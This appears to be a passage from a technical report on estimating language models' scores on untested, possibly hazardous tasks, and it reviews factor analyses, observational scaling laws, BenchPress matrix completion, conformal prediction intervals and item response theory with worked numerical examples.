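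The final factor model is confirmatory, but the researchers adjusted it to fit the data, so they would need scores from new language models to test it properly. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. This lack of variety probably made the general factor look stronger than it is, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten harder and more varied benchmarks, including competition mathematics, coding and customer-service tasks. Parallel analysis again suggested one factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variance. Loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, to 0.94 for the science questions in GPQA Diamond. The factor therefore explained 59 per cent of the variance even in Humanity's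 Last Exam scores. These results are good evidence of a strong general factor but weaker evidence that it is the only one, because parallel analysis also suggested one factor for the 2024 data, which a one-factor model fitted badly.

### Why the number of factors differs

Maimon and colleagues found eight factors where the other teams found one to three.

| Study | Models | Tasks | How the team chose the number | Result |
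|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then fit | A general factor and one group factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser rule and share of variance | Eight uncorrelated factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor |

The choice of tasks explains part of the difference. A factor can only appear if several tasks in the table depend on it. The invented table has only one summarising task, so any ability specific to summarising counts as task-specific variance. With three more summarising tasks, that ability could appear as a factor. Burnell and colleagues had four tests of next-word prediction and found a factor for it, while the tables with 12 and 10 tests had no next-word prediction tests. Maimon and colleagues had the widest selection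 of tasks, from grammar and summarising to toxic comments and medical exams.

A general factor extracted from ten popular benchmarks may barely predict performance on less familiar tasks. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models visual pattern puzzles adapted from a human intelligence test, and the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from only ten models.

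Samples with a wider range of model sizes also have stronger correlations, and therefore a stronger general factor. Kearns argues that factors extracted from such samples are often proxies for size. He proposes a statistical model in which size influences a few capabilities, and those capabilities, plus measurement error, determine the scores. On leaderboard data, this model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis after accounting for complexity, and a dominant factor that seemed to represent size disappeared.

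In the 2024 data, though, parameter count correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The open models in the eight-factor study had only 2 to 27 billion parameters, and seven of the eight factors had little to do with size. This is roughly what one would expect if differences in training are easier to see when models span a narrow range of sizes.

When the sample is small, some factors can be due to chance, especially under the Kaiser rule. A random table with 60 models and 44 tasks would have about 18 eigenvalues above 1, and the eighth largest would be about 1.9. Some of the smaller factors found by Maimon and colleagues might therefore not pass a parallel analysis. Their factor for social and ethical judgement has no loading above 0.38, so it explains at most 14 per cent of any task's variance.

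The team found that the eight factors were stable when models or tasks were removed, but changed substantially when fewer factors were extracted. Removing a random 30 per cent of the models rotated the factors by less than 14 degrees, and removing single tasks rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees. Extracting six or seven factors instead of eight produced angles of 43 to 60 degrees.

Finally, the teams used methods that tend to produce different numbers of factors. Maimon and colleagues used varimax, which would tend to spread a general factor across their eight factors. Burnell and colleagues allowed their factors to correlate, and the correlations of 0.22 to 0.51 are consistent with a modest general factor above them. Others have settled on two dimensions, as with Epoch AI's second component and the two factors in BenchPress. The results conflict less than the factor counts suggest, because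 scores on most common benchmarks share a great deal of variance and the disagreement is mostly about how to divide up the rest.

### What a factor's name means

Researchers name a factor by looking at the tasks with the highest loadings on it. Maimon and colleagues had language models suggest the names, then edited them. Different prompts led to the same interpretations, so the names probably summarise the high-loading tasks fairly. This agreement doesn't show that the tasks depend on the named skill.

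Different teams have classified the same task differently. HellaSwag asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a short description. Ilić and Gignac classed it as a test of reasoning, but it loaded on comprehension in Burnell and colleagues' data and on a factor called general language understanding in Maimon and colleagues' analysis. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, loaded at 0.96 on the reasoning factor in the 2023 study, but its highest loading in the eight-factor study was 0.46, on a factor named for specialised domain knowledge.

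A factor may also reflect the format or difficulty of tasks rather than a skill. Maimon and colleagues noticed that multiple-choice and yes-or-no tasks tended to share factors, as did tasks that require free writing. Easy tasks, on which most models did well, also grouped together regardless of subject. A researcher could name such a group after a skill when its tasks mainly share a format or level of difficulty.

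A factor's name is more convincing if it correctly predicts which new tasks will load on the factor. The name of the reasoning factor found by Burnell and colleagues would have had mixed success. Tests of mathematics and pattern-finding loaded strongly on the factor, as the name suggests. But two tests of deductive reasoning loaded at only 0.40 and 0.28, while a test of spotting toxic comments, which the team had labelled as comprehension, loaded at 0.83.

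This limits how an evaluator can use a factor's name. Suppose an expert says that a hazardous task requires reasoning, and the evaluator picks a proxy with a high loading on a reasoning factor. The evaluator has data on the proxy's loading but only the expert's guess about the hazardous task's loading.

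## Predicting a task that was not run: observational scaling laws and matrix completion

An evaluator who has target-task scores for some models can fit how those scores relate to ordinary benchmark scores, then use that relationship to predict a new model's target score. The two main methods are observational scaling laws, which fit a curve from a few latent factors to one chosen task, and matrix completion, which fills in all the missing cells of a score matrix at once. The evidence for both comes from public benchmarks, where researchers can hide a known score and check the prediction against it.

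### Replacing compute with latent factors

An ordinary scaling law relates a model's performance to the computing power that went into training it. A developer trains several sizes of the same model, plots their error rates against training compute, and extends the curve to larger sizes. For an error rate E between 0 and 1, the curve is often a sigmoid:

E = σ(β log C + α)

Here C is training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and σ is the sigmoid function, the inverse of the logit. The values of α and β differ between model families because developers use different data and training methods. Most open families have only three to five model sizes, too few to fit a reliable curve.

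Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this problem by replacing compute with latent factors. They assumed that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into a few capabilities, but that the same capabilities lead to the same task performance in every family. If so, a single curve can be fitted to models from all families, without training new models or knowing how much compute went into closed ones.

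The team collected 77 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions. The models came from 21 families and had scores on eight common benchmarks. The method has four steps:

1. Fill the gaps in the score matrix, which made up less than 1 per cent of it. Each gap starts at the benchmark's average. The analyst runs a principal component analysis, replaces each filled-in value with the one that the first component implies, and repeats until the values settle.
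2. Extract three principal components. The first explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and all three explained about 97 per cent.
3. Fit the curve E = hσ(βᵀS + α) to models with known scores on the task of interest. S is a model's list of positions on the three components, and βᵀS is their weighted sum. The team kept h between 0.8 and 1, which allows for tasks where even a very weak model gets some answers right.
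4. Convert the result to a compute-equivalent scale, by asking how much compute a model from Meta's Llama-2 family would have needed to perform equally well.

The conversion works because βᵀS + α rises roughly in a straight line with log C inside a single family. If the line for Llama-2 has slope w and intercept b, the equivalent compute C̄ is:

log C̄ = (βᵀS + α − b) / w

This step only changes the units, but it makes the curves easier to read. For a task of unscrambling words, with C̄ in units of 10²¹ FLOP, the fitted curve was:

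logit(accuracy) = 2.00 × log₁₀ C̄ − 6.11

The smallest Llama-2 model used 84 of these units and the largest used 840. The formula gives accuracies of about 9 per cent for the smallest, 44 per cent for the largest, and 85 per cent for a model equivalent to 8,400 units. Someone who had tested only a few models of very different sizes might have thought the ability appeared suddenly.

### Predicting strong models from weak ones

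Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama-2, then predicted the scores of the other 30. They chose four tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because performance seemed to jump unpredictably with size: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the arithmetic tasks, they fitted the curve to even weaker models, because many of the original 47 already had near-perfect scores.

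The three components predicted the stronger models' performance with a lower mean squared error than training compute or model size did. The team then varied the cutoff between weak and strong models to check that the result didn't depend on it. The components had the lower overall error in seven of eight such comparisons.

A second experiment is closer to the evaluator's problem because it used simple tests to predict performance on longer, more realistic tasks. AgentBench and AgentBoard measure how well a model can act over many steps, for example by operating software. The team set aside the top 10 per cent of models on each benchmark, including GPT-4, and predicted their scores with a curve fitted to the rest. The predictions were accurate even though the remaining models had scored more than 10 points lower. But the team had at most 27 models, so it can't have set aside more than about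 three per benchmark. When it set aside the top 20 per cent on AgentBench, the curve somewhat underestimated the strongest models, which is the more dangerous error if the task is hazardous.

The best evidence for the method is a test on models that didn't exist when the team fitted its formulas. The team published the formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than most of the originals. The formulas for the emergent tasks extrapolated well. Those for school mathematics problems did reasonably well, though they were a little off for models that answered without writing out their reasoning. But the new models came out within about four months of the formulas and were base models like the originals, so this tested the formulas on larger models more than on differently built ones.

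The curves can predict well without explaining why a model succeeds. When the formula for three-digit subtraction is rewritten in terms of the original benchmarks, its largest weight, 34.27, is on XWinograd, a multilingual test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and its weight on a similar test in English is −7.96. Subtraction is unlikely to depend on pronouns this way, so the weights probably reflect which of the weaker models happened to be good at both. Ruan and colleagues take the large weights on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, as a sign that programming ability matters for agents. That is plausible, but the subtraction formula shows that the weights alone are weak evidence for it.

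The method also predicted performance less accurately on a task of converting text into phonetic symbols. The curve followed the general rise in performance but didn't match the actual scores, and the team suspects that its eight benchmarks didn't cover the necessary skill. Benchmarks could easily miss a skill needed for a hazardous task too.

### Separating size from capability

Kearns makes a different objection, that observational scaling laws ignore measurement error. A principal component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so errors in the scores carry over into the estimated capabilities. HumanEval, for example, has only 164 problems. If a model can solve half of all problems of that kind, its score has a standard error of about 4 points from the choice of problems alone. HumanEval has a weight of 20.39 in the subtraction formula, so an error of 4 points could change the predicted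 accuracy from 50 to 69 per cent.

Factor analysis allows for measurement error, but if its factors mostly reflect model size, as Kearns suspects, they are less useful for comparing models of similar size. Suppose two models have 70 billion parameters each, but one was trained on far more biology text. If the main factor mostly reflects size, the two models will have similar scores on it, and therefore similar predicted performance on a biology task.

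His alternative, the structured capabilities model, accounts for model size, as scaling laws do, and for measurement error, as factor analysis does. It predicted held-out tasks more accurately than observational scaling laws did. The result is useful, but all the tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a single collection of reasoning problems. It therefore shows only that the capabilities carry over to other tasks in that collection, which are much more alike than a written exam and laboratory work.

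Kearns also criticises the first principal component in observational scaling laws as another substitute for size. This criticism seems only partly fair, since Ruan and colleagues found that their components predicted new scores better than size did, so the components must contain other information. The structured model can also be hard to apply because it needs parameter counts, which many developers keep secret. Only 25 of the 84 mostly recent models that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected for BenchPress had a published size.

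### Filling in a mostly empty table

Observational scaling laws also need nearly complete scores on a fixed set of benchmarks. Developers of frontier models report different benchmarks and drop old ones as they become too easy. In May 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, and only 2,604 of the 11,172 model-benchmark pairs, or 23.3 per cent, had a score. BenchPress predicts the missing scores from whichever ones are available.

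It first applies the logit to percentage scores and rescales each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It then predicts the rescaled score of model m on benchmark b as:

prediction = overall mean + model offset + benchmark offset + uₘ · v_b

Each offset is the difference between the overall mean and the average for that model or that benchmark. The last term adjusts for models that do better on some benchmarks than on others. Both uₘ and v_b are pairs of numbers, and the dot means multiplying the first numbers together, multiplying the second numbers together, and adding the results. BenchPress then reverses the rescaling and the logit to get an ordinary score.

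The program finds these pairs by alternating least squares. It starts with random values of v, finds the values of u that best fit the known scores, then holds u fixed and refits v, and repeats these two steps. A penalty on large values reduces the fitting of noise, and the program averages the results from ten random starts.

We can add a sixth model, F, to the invented table from the start of this report. It scores 70 on the biology exam and 57 on lab troubleshooting, both about one standard deviation above average, and nobody has run the hazardous-knowledge test on it. Without the logit and the last term, its predicted score is one standard deviation above that test's average, or about 63. The last term would lower the prediction if models with a profile like F's tended to do worse on hazardous knowledge.

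Zeng and Papailiopoulos call the score matrix "effectively rank-2" because a completion method simpler than BenchPress predicted hidden scores best when it used two factors. BenchPress uses three numbers for each model, the model's offset and the two entries of u, so it isn't much simpler than an observational scaling law with three components.

To measure accuracy, they hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the data. The median error was 4.6 points, but a few errors were much larger. Some of the error is unavoidable because the published scores are noisy.

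Changing the algorithm doesn't seem to help much. The best of the 84 combinations of method and score transformation they tried had almost the same error. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network on artificial tables to fill gaps in real ones. The network beat a standard regression method on two collections of benchmark scores, one of them an early version of the BenchPress table, and did worse on two others.

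Knowing what the models and benchmarks are helps with prediction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave the language model GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models on a benchmark and asked it to predict another model's score. Its median error was 4.70 points without the model and benchmark names and 3.50 with them. It may have used real knowledge about the models, or it may have remembered published scores.

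BenchPress also ranks models fairly well. On a typical benchmark, it put 83.8 per cent of pairs of models in the right order, and 92.1 per cent of pairs at least five points apart. But many of the pairs are easy to order, because the table runs from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to GPT-5.5. The figures would probably be lower for this year's strongest models alone.

### Predicting newly released models

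Hiding random cells is an easy test in one respect, because the table still contains models released after the one whose scores are missing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore ran a stricter test on 27 models released between early 2025 and the release of GPT-5.1 that November. For each model, BenchPress could use only the scores of models released earlier, plus one, five or ten of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

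The later figures understate the prediction error because the calculation counts revealed scores as predictions with zero error. For a model with 31 known scores, the average for the table, the median error is the sixteenth smallest. After BenchPress has seen ten of the scores, ten errors are zero by definition, so the median is only the sixth smallest of the 21 real errors.

The table below gives rough estimates of the median error on the scores BenchPress had to predict, assuming errors follow a bell curve.

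| Scores revealed | Reported median error | Estimate with 31 known scores | Estimate with 40 known scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 4.83 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Seeing a few of the new model's scores clearly improves predictions of the rest, but going from five scores to ten helps much less than the reported figures suggest. With ten scores, an evaluator can expect the prediction of an unseen score to be off by about 4 to 5 points, and sometimes by much more.

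The same problem affects another headline result. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found five benchmarks from which BenchPress could recover the rest of the table with a median error of 3.93 points, but this median counts every known score on those five as zero error. They also chose the five that gave the best results on this table, and they warn that another table might need a different set.

### What makes a benchmark predictable

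Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested whether prediction benefits from benchmarks on the same subject as the target, which is where evaluators usually look for a proxy. For each of 43 benchmarks, they removed all the others in its category, such as mathematics or coding, and predicted its scores again. The error didn't change detectably. If the removal had no effect, a difference at least as large would arise by chance about 73 per cent of the time.

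Removing every benchmark that correlated with the target at 0.85 or more made BenchPress's predictions significantly worse (p < 0.001). BenchPress therefore seems to need at least one benchmark that correlates closely with the target, whatever that benchmark's subject. This fits Epoch AI's finding that benchmarks in the same category correlated only slightly more than those in different categories.

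This gives evaluators a reason not to trust a proxy just because it looks like the target, but it doesn't show that subject matter is irrelevant. The categories were broad, with one ranging from short factual questions to health advice, and the many remaining benchmarks could make up for those removed. A hazardous task might depend on specialised knowledge that shows up only in a few tests on the same subject, and removing those could make the task much harder to predict.

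Several other conditions affected the error:

- Predictions were worse for benchmarks on which models' scores were widely spread.
- They were also worse when BenchPress had fewer scores on the benchmark it was predicting. In this test, the authors removed three quarters of the scores available for training.
- Models were easier to predict if they had many known scores, or if another model in the table had a very similar profile.
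- The newest third of models were easier to predict from the middle third than from the oldest third.

The BenchPress paper found no clear effect on prediction error from removing other models from the same provider. But the p-value was 0.011 for percentage error, just short of the paper's threshold of 0.01, and 0.094 for error in points. With only 84 models, the test could easily have missed a modest effect, so it is too early to conclude that BenchPress doesn't rely on similarities between models from the same provider.

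These conditions are mostly unfavourable for a hazardous task. Few models will have scores on it, the model of interest will usually be new, and there may be no closely correlated benchmark. Evaluators also cannot check for one until they have several models' scores on the hazardous task.

### Prediction intervals

A predicted score is of limited use without some idea of how wrong it could be. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second, smaller model to estimate the likely error in each cell from how much different prediction methods disagree and how much relevant data the table contains. This second model is fairly good at identifying reliable predictions, since the median error was only 1.83 points among the 20 per cent it rated most reliable.

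They then used conformal calibration to turn these estimates into 90 per cent prediction intervals. In its usual form, the method takes cells with known scores that were not used in the fitting and divides each cell's actual error by its estimated error. It then sorts the ratios and, with 99 cells, takes the ninetieth smallest. If that ratio is 2.5, a new cell with a predicted score of 40 and an estimated error of 4 points has an interval of 40 plus or minus 10, or 30 to 50.

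This works even if errors don't follow a bell curve and the two-factor description is wrong, but it requires the new cell to be exchangeable with the calibration cells, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. That is doubtful for a score nobody has measured, because the calibration cells all contain published scores, which are more common for popular models and benchmarks. A cell may be empty because the developer got a bad result and left it out, or because the task is too dangerous to run.

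The 90 per cent is also an average over many cells. If popular benchmarks made up 89 per cent of the cells, the intervals could contain 95 per cent of the true scores on those and only 50 per cent of the rest, and the average would still be 90 per cent. An evaluator with one unusual task can't tell from the average how reliable the interval is for that task.

Ruan and colleagues calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals around their curves, and the observed scores they plotted fell inside them. The intervals could be wider for tasks such as the Persian questions, where very few of the weaker models scored above chance. Such intervals normally rest on the assumptions that the curve keeps its shape beyond the fitted models and that each model is an independent observation. Models from the same family often have similar errors, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

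### When no model has a target score

All these methods need scores on the target from some models. Fitting an observational scaling law requires estimating up to five values from those scores: h, α and the three weights in β. BenchPress needs the target's average and spread and the two numbers in v, and its authors kept only benchmarks with scores from at least eight models. The structured capabilities model needs the target's loadings. Even GPT-5.5 was given the scores of five other models on the benchmark it was predicting.

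An evaluator can use fairly few models if they are chosen well. Ruan and colleagues chose the model families whose positions on the three components gave the lowest expected prediction error. With 12 models chosen this way, they got nearly the same curves for school mathematics problems as with all 47. Random selections did much worse, even with 20 models. The method needs only ordinary benchmark scores, so an institute could use it to decide which models to put through an expensive test.

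Some of those models must have partly succeeded at the target. For harder benchmarks, the team had to include stronger models in the fit to get enough scores above chance. If every model fails completely, the target's column contains only zeros. The evaluator then knows that current models can't do the task, but can't estimate how much more capable a model would have to be.

When no model has a target score, the evaluator can still work out where a new model stands on the shared factors. Using BenchPress, they could find, for example, that the model is two standard deviations above average on ordinary benchmarks. But because the target column is empty, the penalty on large values pushes v to zero. The prediction is then just the model's general offset, and the evaluator has no target average or spread with which to convert it into a target score.

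An expert could estimate the missing loading. If they put the target's loading on the general factor between 0.6 and 0.9, a model two standard deviations above average on that factor should be 1.2 to 1.8 standard deviations above average on the target. The typical error would be 0.8 standard deviations with the lower loading and 0.44 with the higher one. These ranges show how much the conclusion depends on the expert's guess. They don't show how capable the model is in practice, since a model could be well above average at growing a pathogen and still fail every time.

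Zeng and Papailiopoulos also mention work by Jungsoo Park and colleagues, who had language models predict benchmark scores from written descriptions alone. An evaluator could try this with a hazardous task, but would have no result to check the prediction against.

Even one or two real results would help, but less than one might hope. In NIST's virus example, the laboratory trial of model A fixes one point on the line between written scores and laboratory help, but the slope would still be a guess. A second model's result would determine a straight line exactly, but two points can't show how far other models fall from it.

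## Item response theory: comparing tasks question by question

The methods described so far mostly work from benchmark scores, which are averages over many questions. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models long used in educational testing, works with individual questions. It gives the probability of a correct answer based on the respondent's ability and the question's properties. If a model scores 90 on a proxy and 10 on a target, the target might require a different ability or just more of the same one. IRT can help an evaluator distinguish these cases if some models have attempted the target's questions.

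### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The simplest version, the Rasch model, has one parameter per question:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

Here θ is the respondent's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ is the sigmoid function. Ability and difficulty share one scale. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) explains that a question's difficulty is the ability at which a respondent has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73 per cent for a respondent one unit above that level and 27 per cent for one a unit below it.

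The two-parameter version adds discrimination, a, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

If a is 0.5, increasing ability from one unit below the question's difficulty to one unit above it raises the chance of success from 38 to 62 per cent. If a is 1.5, the same increase raises it from 18 to 82 per cent. A three-parameter version allows for guessing by adding a minimum chance of success, such as 25 per cent for a question with four options.

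When questions differ in discrimination, a model's ability estimate depends on which ones it gets right, so two models with the same accuracy can get different estimates (*Position*, 2025). Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found this in MMLU's questions on high school government and politics. Models derived from Mistral, an open model family, mostly fell in a separate band, with different ability estimates from other models with similar average scores. The bands nearly merged when the researchers weighted each question by its discrimination. But the fitting method forces weighted scores and ability estimates to agree, so this doesn't show that the difference between families had disappeared.

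### Saturation

Suppose every question on a proxy has difficulty 0, every question on a target has difficulty 2.5, and all have a discrimination of 1.5. Both tasks measure the same ability. The table gives the expected scores in per cent.

| Ability | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5 | 0.1 |
| −1 | 18 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 2 |
| 1 | 82 | 10 |
| 2 | 95 | 32 |
| 3 | 99 | 68 |

A model with ability 1 answers 82 per cent of the proxy questions correctly but only about 10 per cent of the target questions. As ability rises from 2 to 3, the proxy score goes up by 4 points and the target score more than doubles. The proxy is saturated by then, meaning models score so close to the maximum that further progress hardly shows. An evaluator watching only the proxy would conclude that models had stopped improving just as they were becoming good at the target.

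Difficulty alone can also lower a correlation. Across the first five rows, Pearson's correlation between the two tasks is 0.82, even though a single ability determines both scores without noise. Applying a logit transform to the scores raises the correlation to 1. Real tasks mix easy and hard questions, so their scores usually rise more gradually with ability than the scores in this example.

### Where a proxy stops telling models apart

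The information function describes how much a question reveals about a respondent at each level of ability. For the two-parameter model it is:

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

Information is highest where the chance of success is 50 per cent, and falls towards zero where nearly every model succeeds or nearly every model fails. An analyst adds it up over all the questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is then 1 divided by the square root of the total. With 100 questions on each invented task, the standard errors are:

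| Ability | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.14 |

The proxy is a better test than the target for weak models but a worse one for strong models. On 100 proxy questions, the expected scores of two models with abilities 3 and 3.5 differ by about half a question, which is too small to distinguish from chance. On the target, their expected scores are 68 and 82 per cent. Adding harder questions to the proxy would help much more than adding questions of the same kind, since it would take about 2,300 of the existing kind to measure a model at ability 3 as precisely as 100 measure one at ability 0.

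Guessing makes a question less informative about low-ability models, because some of their correct answers are lucky. For a proxy question with four options, guessing reduces the information about a model at ability −1 from 0.34 to 0.12.

Some questions provide little information about a model at any ability level. Takayama and Shimizu estimated an average discrimination of 1.93 for the government and politics questions but only 0.16 for high school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 questions had a discrimination of zero. With each measured at its own difficulty, a question at the lower average gives about 1/150 as much information as one at the higher. The mathematics values may be low partly because most of the data came from a leaderboard that records the probability a model gives to each answer option, without letting it write out any working. The same questions could be more informative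 if models were allowed to reason first.

### Questions that need several abilities

In the multidimensional version, a question has a separate discrimination for each ability:

P(correct) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − b)

These discriminations serve the same purpose as loadings. Hardy and colleagues cite a 1987 proof that IRT and factor analysis are equivalent for answers marked right or wrong. For one ability with a standard deviation of 1, a discrimination of 1.5 corresponds to a loading of about 0.66.

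Suppose two models both have a general ability of 1, but the first has a practical laboratory skill of 1 and the second has −1. A proxy question that depends only on general ability, with a discrimination of 1.5 and b = 0, gives each model an 82 per cent chance of answering correctly. A target question with the same general discrimination, a discrimination of 1 for laboratory skill, and b = 1 gives the first model an 82 per cent chance and the second 38 per cent. Adding more proxy questions that depend only on general ability would not reveal the difference in laboratory skill.

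In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate 35 mathematical abilities for 41 models. A language model labelled each question with the abilities it required, and experts checked a random tenth of the labels. The team then fitted a neural-network version of multidimensional IRT. For abilities with more than ten questions in each of two benchmarks, the median correlation between the two benchmarks' estimates was 0.66.

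The method also predicted whether models would answer unseen questions correctly, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The small drop across benchmarks is encouraging for using one task to predict another, although all the benchmarks tested mathematics. It is weaker evidence that the 35 abilities are distinct, because a model that is good at all mathematics would get consistently high estimates on every one. To show that they are distinct, the correlation of 0.66 would need to be clearly higher than the correlation between different abilities.

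### Six structures for one leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues' *AI Cartography* analyses answers to individual questions from 4,287 submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard up to March 2025. The leaderboard's six benchmarks contain nearly 21,000 questions, too many to fit at once, so the team ran 400 rounds of fitting, each on a small random sample of questions from every benchmark, and combined the results.

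In each round they compared six structures. Four were the single-factor, correlated-factor, hierarchical and bifactor structures described earlier. The fifth gave each benchmark its own factor, with no correlation between the factors. The sixth was a bifactor structure whose benchmark factors could correlate.

| Structure | CFI | SRMR | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
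| Single factor | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

The team preferred the ordinary bifactor structure, the best compromise among the six, because it fitted the correlations fairly well and also predicted held-out answers. The correlated version fitted better but predicted much worse, a sign of overfitting. Still, the ordinary bifactor structure leaves a good deal unexplained. It misses the usual standards for CFI and SRMR, though its RMSEA of 0.05 is within the usual limit. Hardy and colleagues argue that fixed limits suit smaller studies and that RMSEA can exaggerate minor errors in a sample this large, but the point about RMSEA doesn't explain the poor CFI and SRMR.

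The AUC column provides little evidence about links between benchmarks. Independent factors predicted held-out answers as well as the bifactor structure did, presumably because a model's other answers on a benchmark are enough to predict the held-out ones. The evidence for a general factor comes from the correlations, which independent factors fit very badly.

The team also shuffled the questions so that each "benchmark" contained a random mixture. The bifactor structure's CFI fell by only about 0.05, so it fit about as well as correlated factors did with the true labels. Once there is a general factor, then, knowing which benchmark a question belongs to improves the fit only modestly. The benchmark-specific factors were also hard to measure from these small samples. Reliability was 0.85 for the general factor and 0.68 for the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, but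 no more than 0.29 for the factors specific to four of the other benchmarks.

In a separate analysis, Hardy and colleagues divided the variation in benchmark scores among possible sources. About 9 per cent was associated with the contributor, a category that combines the account that uploaded the model with whether the model and its base are still available. Architecture accounted for 4 per cent and the type of tuning for 2 per cent. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for another 43 per cent, but these cannot affect how models rank on the same benchmarks. Excluding them raises the contributor's share to about 15 per cent. The team doesn't treat this as a causal effect. Contributors differ in their training data, computing power and tuning methods, and the category probably reflects all of these.

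Ranking models on the general factor, after adjusting for this kind of variation, gave much the same overall order as the leaderboard (Spearman correlation 0.86). The two rankings disagreed most about the strongest models, and only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1 per cent stayed in the top 1 per cent. Hardy and colleagues attribute the changes to noise in the leaderboard. Some may instead reflect real strengths in particular benchmarks, which count towards a leaderboard average but not towards a general factor.

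### Questions that stay correlated

IRT normally assumes local independence, meaning that once a model's ability is known, its answer to one question doesn't help predict its answer to another. If a model has an 82 per cent chance of getting each of two questions right, it should get both right about 67 per cent of the time. A much higher figure would suggest that the questions share something besides the ability being measured, such as a text passage or an answer format.

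Hardy and colleagues tested this assumption by checking, for each pair of questions, whether letting the remainders correlate would improve the fit. Correlations persisted under all six structures, which generally underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks were related. One exception was the connection between IFEval and MuSR, a test of reasoning through several steps without strict logic, which they overestimated. Training may explain this exception, because models using a chat template, a fixed format for conversations, tended to be higher on the factor specific to IFEval and lower on the one specific to MuSR.

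Leftover correlations make a test look more precise than it is. If a test has 100 questions in 20 groups of five, and a model always gets all five questions in a group right or all five wrong, the test contains only 20 separate pieces of evidence. A standard error that treats the 100 questions as independent would be too small by a factor of about 2.2. The general factor may also look stronger than it is. The team notes that bifactor models are known to overstate it in human data and to absorb leftover correlations, and that nobody has studied whether this happens with language models.

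The assumption is especially doubtful for a laboratory task scored step by step. If a model's instructions ruin the sample at step two, the remaining steps fail even if the model could have given correct instructions for them. An evaluator could test each step separately from a correct starting point, but this would not measure whether the model can recover from its own mistakes.

### Putting a proxy and a target on one scale

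The ability scale has no natural zero or unit. The predicted probabilities stay the same if you add 3 to every ability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every discrimination. Analysts therefore usually set the average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. If one team does this for a proxy with small open models and another does it for a target with frontier models, an ability of 1 will mean different things on the two scales. Papers also follow different conventions. In *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a smaller b means a harder question.

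Shared questions can link the two scales. Suppose ten questions appear in both tests. Their difficulties average 1.0 on the proxy scale, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and 0 on the target scale, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The conversion is then:

difficulty on proxy scale = 1.5 × difficulty on target scale + 1.0

A target question with difficulty 2 on its own scale has difficulty 4 on the proxy scale, and an evaluator can see how far a new model is from answering it.

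Models that have taken both tests can also link the tests. The analyst fits all the answers together and gives each shared model a single ability. This also lets models be compared when they answered different questions. In the invented example, a model with ability 2 that took only the target would score 32 per cent, and one with ability 0 that took only the proxy would score 50 per cent. Their averages rank the weaker model higher, while a linked scale would correct for difficulty. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) examined this problem with 8 to 12 systems. Outside language tasks, it generated its data from the two-parameter formula, so those results show how well IRT works when its assumptions are true.

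Linking requires the two tests to measure the same ability, and the shared questions or models to behave the same way in both. Takayama and Shimizu's analysis shows how these conditions can fail. They combined MMLU answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard with answers from HELM, a set of evaluations run at Stanford. Of 6,544 models, 6,465 appeared only on the leaderboard, 57 only in HELM and 22 in both. The 22 shared models tended to have higher estimated ability based on their HELM answers than on their leaderboard answers.

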